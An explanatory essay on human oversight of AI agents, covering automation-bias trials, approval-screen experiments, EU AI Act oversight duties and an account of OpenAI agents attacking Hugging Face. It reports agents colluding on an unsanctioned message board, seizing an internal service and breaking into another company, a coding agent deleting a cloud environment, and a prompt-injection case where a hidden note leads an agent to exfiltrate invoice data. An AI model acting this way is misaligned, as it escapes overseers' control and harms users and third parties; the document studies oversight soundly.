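Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it. Trials have measured it in physicians, who have the expertise to disagree with the machine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's normal recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

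Physicians given normal advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and the difference for the first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points. If the whole drop came from the three cases with flawed advice, the drop in those cases was about twice the average across all cases.

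The trial measured how much worse physicians did with wrong AI advice than with good AI advice. It had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did include that comparison. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. For each question, the physicians recorded their own answer, saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, and could then revise theirs. The assistant's errors were mistakes it made itself rather than ones the researchers planted.

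Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened for each combination of first answers:

| Assistant | Physician at first | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
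| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The assistant alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians who reviewed its answers. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers but replaced 67 of its 644 right answers with wrong ones. In the earlier model of a coordinator that both catches and introduces errors, they would catch 34% of errors and spoil 10% of good results. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a physician in a clinic can examine the patient and learn things that the assistant doesn't know.

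Physicians resisted bad advice much better when none of the sources seemed to support it. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These samples are small. Citations also helped physicians accept good advice, so removing them would do some harm.

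*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI support. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher dermatology rate. Calculated the same way, the dermatology rate would be 17 out of 736, or 2.3%.

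Human review can improve if something directs the reviewer's attention. In another randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of its answer. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was based on the average rating given by three language models from different families. If all three missed the same mistake, a green light could make the physician less likely to question it.

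### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

The experiments so far measured decisions over minutes or hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that over longer periods, "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, actions and results faster than a person can review them, so the person falls back on shortcuts. The person also gets less practice because the agent does the work, and gradually loses the skill and awareness needed to spot mistakes.

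In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in, yet the operator is most needed in the rare and difficult cases the machine can't handle.

Evidence from the use of agents supports the claim about overload. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who had difficulty reviewing code written by agents and sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The developers also did preventive work before the agent started, so they did more than passively approve its work. The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught fell from about 17% to about 5%.

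But that decline happened within a single session, so it looks like fatigue, which a break might reverse. Loss of skill would persist after a night's sleep. For this part of the argument, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from older automation and chatbots. They cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. A direct test would measure how well developers find faults without help, before and after six months of supervising agents.

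An experiment with mammograms suggests that a loss of skill would make people worse at oversight. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy was 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise gave some protection against wrong suggestions. However, the suggestions were simulated and didn't come from a language model, and the study compared different radiologists rather than following the same ones as their skills changed.

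The most speculative step in the argument is that training could make careful review even harder. Companies can use people's approvals as a signal of what an agent did well, so if tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of those summaries. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people already prefer chatbots that agree with them. They present the full feedback loop as a potential risk and give no example of it happening to an agent.

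One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence of adaptation, but it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

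The paper's proposed remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The dermatologists recorded their view first and still dropped the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Since every physician in that study recorded a view first, the study can't show whether they would have done worse otherwise.

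Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment used its dangerous command in much the same way. A company could use such tests to learn how many prompts its reviewers can handle before they need a break, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the tests would also be a form of workplace surveillance.

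### When every step looks harmless

A reviewer can judge every prompt correctly and still approve a result they would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

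Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see in such cases. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
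| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Human review clearly worked better when reviewers had the relevant facts, though they took about twice as long per decision and refused a few more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but after statistical adjustment the difference from the full log could plausibly have been zero. When the violation depended on several steps in sequence, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers judging invented cases, so the exact rates may not apply in a workplace.

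Huang makes the same argument about real incidents. A record could show 47 approvals without showing what they led to. In one incident, Amazon engineers had authorised a tool to help with coding, and it decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. However, deletion is alarming on its own, so a clear prompt at that moment might have prevented the outage. The invoice case is a better example of a harm that no single prompt would reveal.

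Asking users to approve a plan can move the decision closer to the result, and they seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. But the agent may depart from the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

Multi-agent systems make it still harder to know what someone has authorised. Suppose the heat-pump team's coordinator tells a worker to delete some old energy data. A filter that watches only the worker would mistake this instruction for a request from the user and treat the deletion as authorised. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks the task when the coordinator hands it over, while it is still clear that an agent chose the task. It also reviews the worker's actions before the results go back, because something the worker read could have misled it.

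### Sending a person fewer requests

If people can't judge a thousand prompts well, a filter could pick out the few that need judgement. Take the same 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. Suppose a filter approves 950 and sends the other 50, including eight of the harmful ones, to a careful reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests. Two harmful requests get past the filter and the reviewer misses an average of 0.8, so about three get through, compared with nine when a person approves at random.

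The reviewer's job also takes less time. At 33 seconds each, the median time with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, 50 requests take less than half an hour, compared with over nine hours for 1,000. About one in six of the requests that reach the reviewer is harmful, instead of one in a hundred, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert.

Other arrangements give these results:

| Who decides | Requests a person reads | Harmful requests that get through |
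|---|---|---|
| A person who approves 93% at random | All 1,000 in principle | 9.3 |
| The filter, then a reviewer who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 50 | 8.9 |
| The filter, then a reviewer who catches 90% | 50 | 2.8 |
| The filter, which blocks all 50 | 0 | 2.0 |
| A reviewer who catches 90% of everything | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The filter is almost useless if the reviewer approves the requests it sends without checking them. Blocking all 50 requests stops more harm than asking a person, but it also blocks 42 harmless ones. A person who reads all 1,000 carefully gets the best result, but that would be hard to keep up for nine hours. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

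The filter is itself a single judge. Nobody else sees the requests it approves, so even a perfect reviewer can't reduce the number of harmful requests that get through below two. Auto mode differs somewhat from the filter in this example, because it usually blocks a risky action and lets Claude look for a safer route. It goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

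Anthropic's first version of the filter ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was judging another's actions, and the two may share blind spots. But the filter avoids one problem that affected the manager agent in Anthropic's shop. The agent can't talk the filter into an exception, because the filter sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations.

In Anthropic's published tests, the filter blocked very few harmless actions but let through a noticeable minority of dangerous ones. Willison agrees that it is better than constant prompts but points out that some harmful actions still get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite its history.

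Users know what they meant, which gives them an advantage here that a better filter might not remove. When an action is clearly dangerous and only consent is in doubt, a system could ask the user about that one action and state its effect in plain words. This would take less of the user's attention than asking about every command, but it would work only if the filter could detect that its evidence of consent was weak.

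## The European duty of human oversight and the question of who answers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It divides this duty between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

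### What the provider must build

Article 14 sets the design requirements. Under the amended text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the overseers must be able to:

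- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

The provider has to enable these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", which depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so two products could meet its wording even if recruiters caught most of the errors in one and hardly any in the other.

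The Act's treatment of automation bias is particularly weak. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when given wrong advice, despite their training. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. Article 14 addresses the bias through how the provider supplies the system, while Article 26, on deployers, doesn't mention it. Yet the employer decides how many lists a recruiter must approve in a day, which probably affects the bias at least as much as the design of the screen.

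The law is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, migration, border and asylum work. Article 14 doesn't require a second reviewer for a hiring system.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the wording of May 2026, requires the deployer to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also:

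- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- suspend the system if normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the provider and the authorities
- tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them

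The deployer can largely decide how to organise its staff to do all this. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight properly. A chart can show that a recruiter is in charge of a list, but not whether she has had any training or has the authority to reject the list.

### Which systems the rules cover, and from when

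The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for both groups in 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Annex III delay gives employers 16 more months.

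An employer can't avoid these duties just by having a person approve the result. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft guidelines from the Commission, reports that human involvement alone doesn't change a system's classification and matters only as evidence that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a system may be high-risk even if a recruiter is formally responsible for the final decision, provided the system's output heavily influences who advances.

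### A hiring system with four agents

Suppose a vendor sells a system in which four agents screen job applicants, a coordinator ranks them, and a recruiter approves the list. The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples of hiring tools that come close to each part:

| Part | Job | How the Commission treats a similar tool |
|---|---|---|
| CV agent | Organises information from CVs in a database | Exempt |
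| Licence agent | Confirms professional licences in official registers | Exempt |
| Answer agent | Scores applicants' written answers | High-risk |
| Matching agent | Compares each applicant's experience with the job description | High-risk |
| Coordinator | Combines the results and ranks the applicants | High-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking |

The vendor probably couldn't avoid the rules by presenting the system as a set of small tools. On their own, the first two agents would be exempt because they wouldn't influence who gets the job, but here their results feed into a ranking.

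Suppose 400 people apply and the coordinator shows the recruiter the top 20. She reads those 20 applications and approves the list. Nobody has read the other 380, so the system's rejections are unchecked. If the system mistakenly ranked a strong applicant 150th, she can't tell from what she was shown.

Reading every application at three minutes each would take 20 hours, which would defeat the purpose of the system. Reading a random sample of the rejections is more practical. If 19 of the 380 rejections are mistakes, a sample of 30 would take an hour and a half to read and would include at least one mistake about 80% of the time, though she would still have to recognise it.

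To do that, she needs more than the coordinator's final score. Suppose the matching agent treats a two-year break to care for a child as a lack of experience, and the coordinator uses this result in calculating an overall score of 61 out of 100. A recruiter who sees only the 61 has no reason to object. If the screen also shows each agent's result and the part of the application behind it, she can spot and reverse the error. Article 14 would give the vendor a strong reason to include these details, because the recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly.

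If the system also sends rejection emails, a stop button that halts only the coordinator wouldn't leave the system in a safe state, because another agent could go on sending them. The button would have to stop all the agents and leave every application open.

The employer must keep the logs only if it controls them. If the system runs on the vendor's computers, the employer's contract with the vendor should settle who keeps the logs and who can read them. Even complete logs may not reveal which agent caused a bad ranking, since people and automated methods often attribute the same failure to different sources.

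### Lists that look fair one at a time

Huang criticises Article 14 for requiring effective oversight without specifying the level of oversight. A person can oversee single operations, whole tasks or outcomes that build up over time. In the hiring system, an operation might be reading one CV, a task might be producing one shortlist, and the outcomes might be a year of shortlists.

The level matters because a bias can be invisible in any one list. Suppose 40% of applicants are women, men and women are equally qualified, and each shortlist has five names. A fair process would produce a list with one woman or none about a third of the time, so a recruiter who sees such a list has little reason to refuse it. Over 50 lists, a fair process would select about 100 women for the 250 places. A total of 63 would be nearly five standard deviations below that, too large a gap to attribute to chance.

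A recruiter could therefore judge each list sensibly and still approve a discriminatory process. Someone else, such as the head of recruitment, has to look at the year's results and have the power to suspend the system. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the system, which could cover this kind of check, but the article doesn't describe one.

### The case for one named decider

Companies often respond to these problems by naming one person who has the final say. The argument for doing so has three premises:

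1. Someone must answer for the decision.
2. A person can answer for a decision only if they had the information, the time and the power to refuse it.
3. Naming a person as the decider gives them all three.

If the premises are true, naming the recruiter as the decider produces someone who can properly answer for the list.

The first premise is hard to deny, but an organisation can also answer for a decision. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, and neither article makes the recruiter personally responsible for the outcome.

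The second premise is a matter of fairness. A recruiter doesn't deserve blame for an error that her screen hid, or for a list she wasn't allowed to reject. The two articles cover information and the power to refuse quite well. Neither mentions the overseer's time, although the "support" that a deployer must provide could be read to include it.

The third premise is much weaker. Suppose the recruiter has to approve twelve lists a day. For each list, reading the 20 selected applications takes an hour and reading the sample of rejections takes another hour and a half, so checking all twelve would take 30 hours. She wouldn't have time to check them all, even though being the named decider gives her authority over them.

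### When the named person absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves.

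The recruiter could easily end up in the same position. If an applicant proves discrimination, the vendor can say that its system only made recommendations, and the employer can say that the recruiter signed off on them. Both statements would be true, even if she had only 40 minutes to review a list that needed two and a half hours.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shifting responsibility away from the agencies and vendors that chose it. He proposes requiring an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works.

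The AI Act avoids part of this problem. A human approver doesn't change a system's classification, so an employer can't use the recruiter's signature to escape the other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 also treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires the evidence that Green wants, such as a trial that measures how many bad rankings recruiters catch at their normal workload.

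Defenders of a named decider can reply that even an imperfect overseer has an incentive to check. A single recruiter who knows she will have to explain the list to a rejected applicant has a reason to read it carefully, ask for better information and complain about the workload, whereas five people who share responsibility for the list may each assume that another has read it.

This is a good reply when the person can act on the incentive. A recruiter with three lists a day may well check them more carefully if her name is on them. With twelve, she can't check them all properly however worried she is, and she may be safest writing notes that will protect her later. None of the approval experiments described earlier varied how accountable the reviewer was, so they can't show how large the effect is.

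The incentive would be more useful if it fell on the person who controls the conditions of the review. If the recruiter takes all the blame, the people who could hire a second recruiter have less reason to do so. The head of recruitment could instead answer for the number of lists per recruiter, the random samples and the yearly results, while the recruiter answered for lists that she had enough time and information to judge.

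### How other guidance divides responsibility

In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry announced guidance specifically for agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework recommends technical and organisational measures to companies that deploy agents.

Under the framework, humans stay accountable for what agents do. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary, explains that an organisation should tie each agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions. This would make it easier to find out who was in charge of the matching agent, for example. But if an agent is tied to a department, each member may assume that a colleague is paying attention. Article 26, by contrast, requires the deployer to assign oversight to individual people.

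The framework also covers responsibilities outside the organisation. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, advises companies entering Singapore to define the duties of outside vendors as well as their own staff. The Mondaq version of its article adds that companies should tell users which actions an agent may take, how it handles data and what users are responsible for. Users should also have a person to turn to when something goes wrong. The framework advises companies to train staff to keep their basic skills, because agents take over entry-level tasks. A recruiter would need those skills to notice a bad ranking.

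Fintech News Singapore reports that the risks named by Singapore's regulator include automation bias towards systems that have performed reliably in the past.

The 2025 guide by Reid and colleagues from the Gradient Institute assumes a simpler situation, in which a single organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. An employer that builds its own hiring agents meets this assumption, but one that buys them from a vendor may not be able to change the coordinator at all. The guide helps organisations identify and analyse risks, and leaves each organisation to decide which to accept.

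Its main warning is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe by itself, because errors spread and agents misunderstand one another. This still matters for a divided system, because if a vendor tests its four screening agents separately and the employer adds its own coordinator, each may believe the other has tested the combination.

The three approaches divide the work roughly as follows:

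| | Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework | Gradient guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or vendor | Makes effective oversight possible | Has defined duties as an outside party | Separate control by a vendor is outside the guide's setting |
| Organisation that deploys the agents | Assigns capable overseers, monitors and suspends | Allocates duties and remains accountable | Controls all the agents and analyses their combined risks |
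| Person who uses or supervises them | Must receive the means to understand, override and stop | Authorises actions and learns what they are responsible for | May take part as a supervisor, but interactions between agents are the focus |

Huang finds the same gap in Singapore's framework as in Article 14. The framework relies largely on identifying important risks and points of intervention in advance, so it may miss harm that builds up through permitted steps. Under all three approaches, someone still needs to look at the year's shortlists as a whole.

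### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hiring system has a clear point at which a person can approve or refuse. There was no such point in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone, but they found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board and organised the attack among themselves.

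*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent became a key coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, but METR estimates that these were only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed work on and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to manage conflicts.

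In the attack described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no agent had the final say, which made refusals less effective. Some agents recognised the attack as wrong and declined to take part, but the others carried on without them. A coordinator in sole charge might have ended the attack by refusing, though one determined to attack could have directed all the agents. Another agent paused because it doubted that its next step was allowed, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO". It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

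People at OpenAI had several chances to notice. The company's technical report and blog post give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
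| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and tightened access |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't yet know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, with no known link to Hugging Face |
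| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim announced it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

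According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 and 6 July weren't aware of the message board or of how much the agents' communication mattered. But an internal team had seen such activity in May, and responders had identified the message board eight days before the July response. A named decision-maker at the top would have had the authority to keep the tests closed but not the information that justified it.

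The on-call staff of 27 June could become a moral crumple zone, because their advice is the easiest decision to criticise afterwards. They may not have known what the other team had seen in May. The published account does not identify who could have ordered the test to stop if the on-call staff had advised stopping it.

This account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and read over a thousand agent records, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published.

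People couldn't realistically have supervised the agents by reading more of their output. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and at ten seconds each, a person would need about 194 hours to look at them all. Even METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI says its existing automated monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company hadn't switched them on for these tests.

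Its new rules deal with both the missing information and the unclear authority. They specify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Monitors now alert researchers and security engineers directly. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

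On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had concluded that it needed to stop. Under the new 30-minute rule, the same uncertainty about a severe alert would lead to a pause. But if most alerts turn out to be false, responders may get used to clearing them quickly, much as Claude Code's users got used to approving commands.
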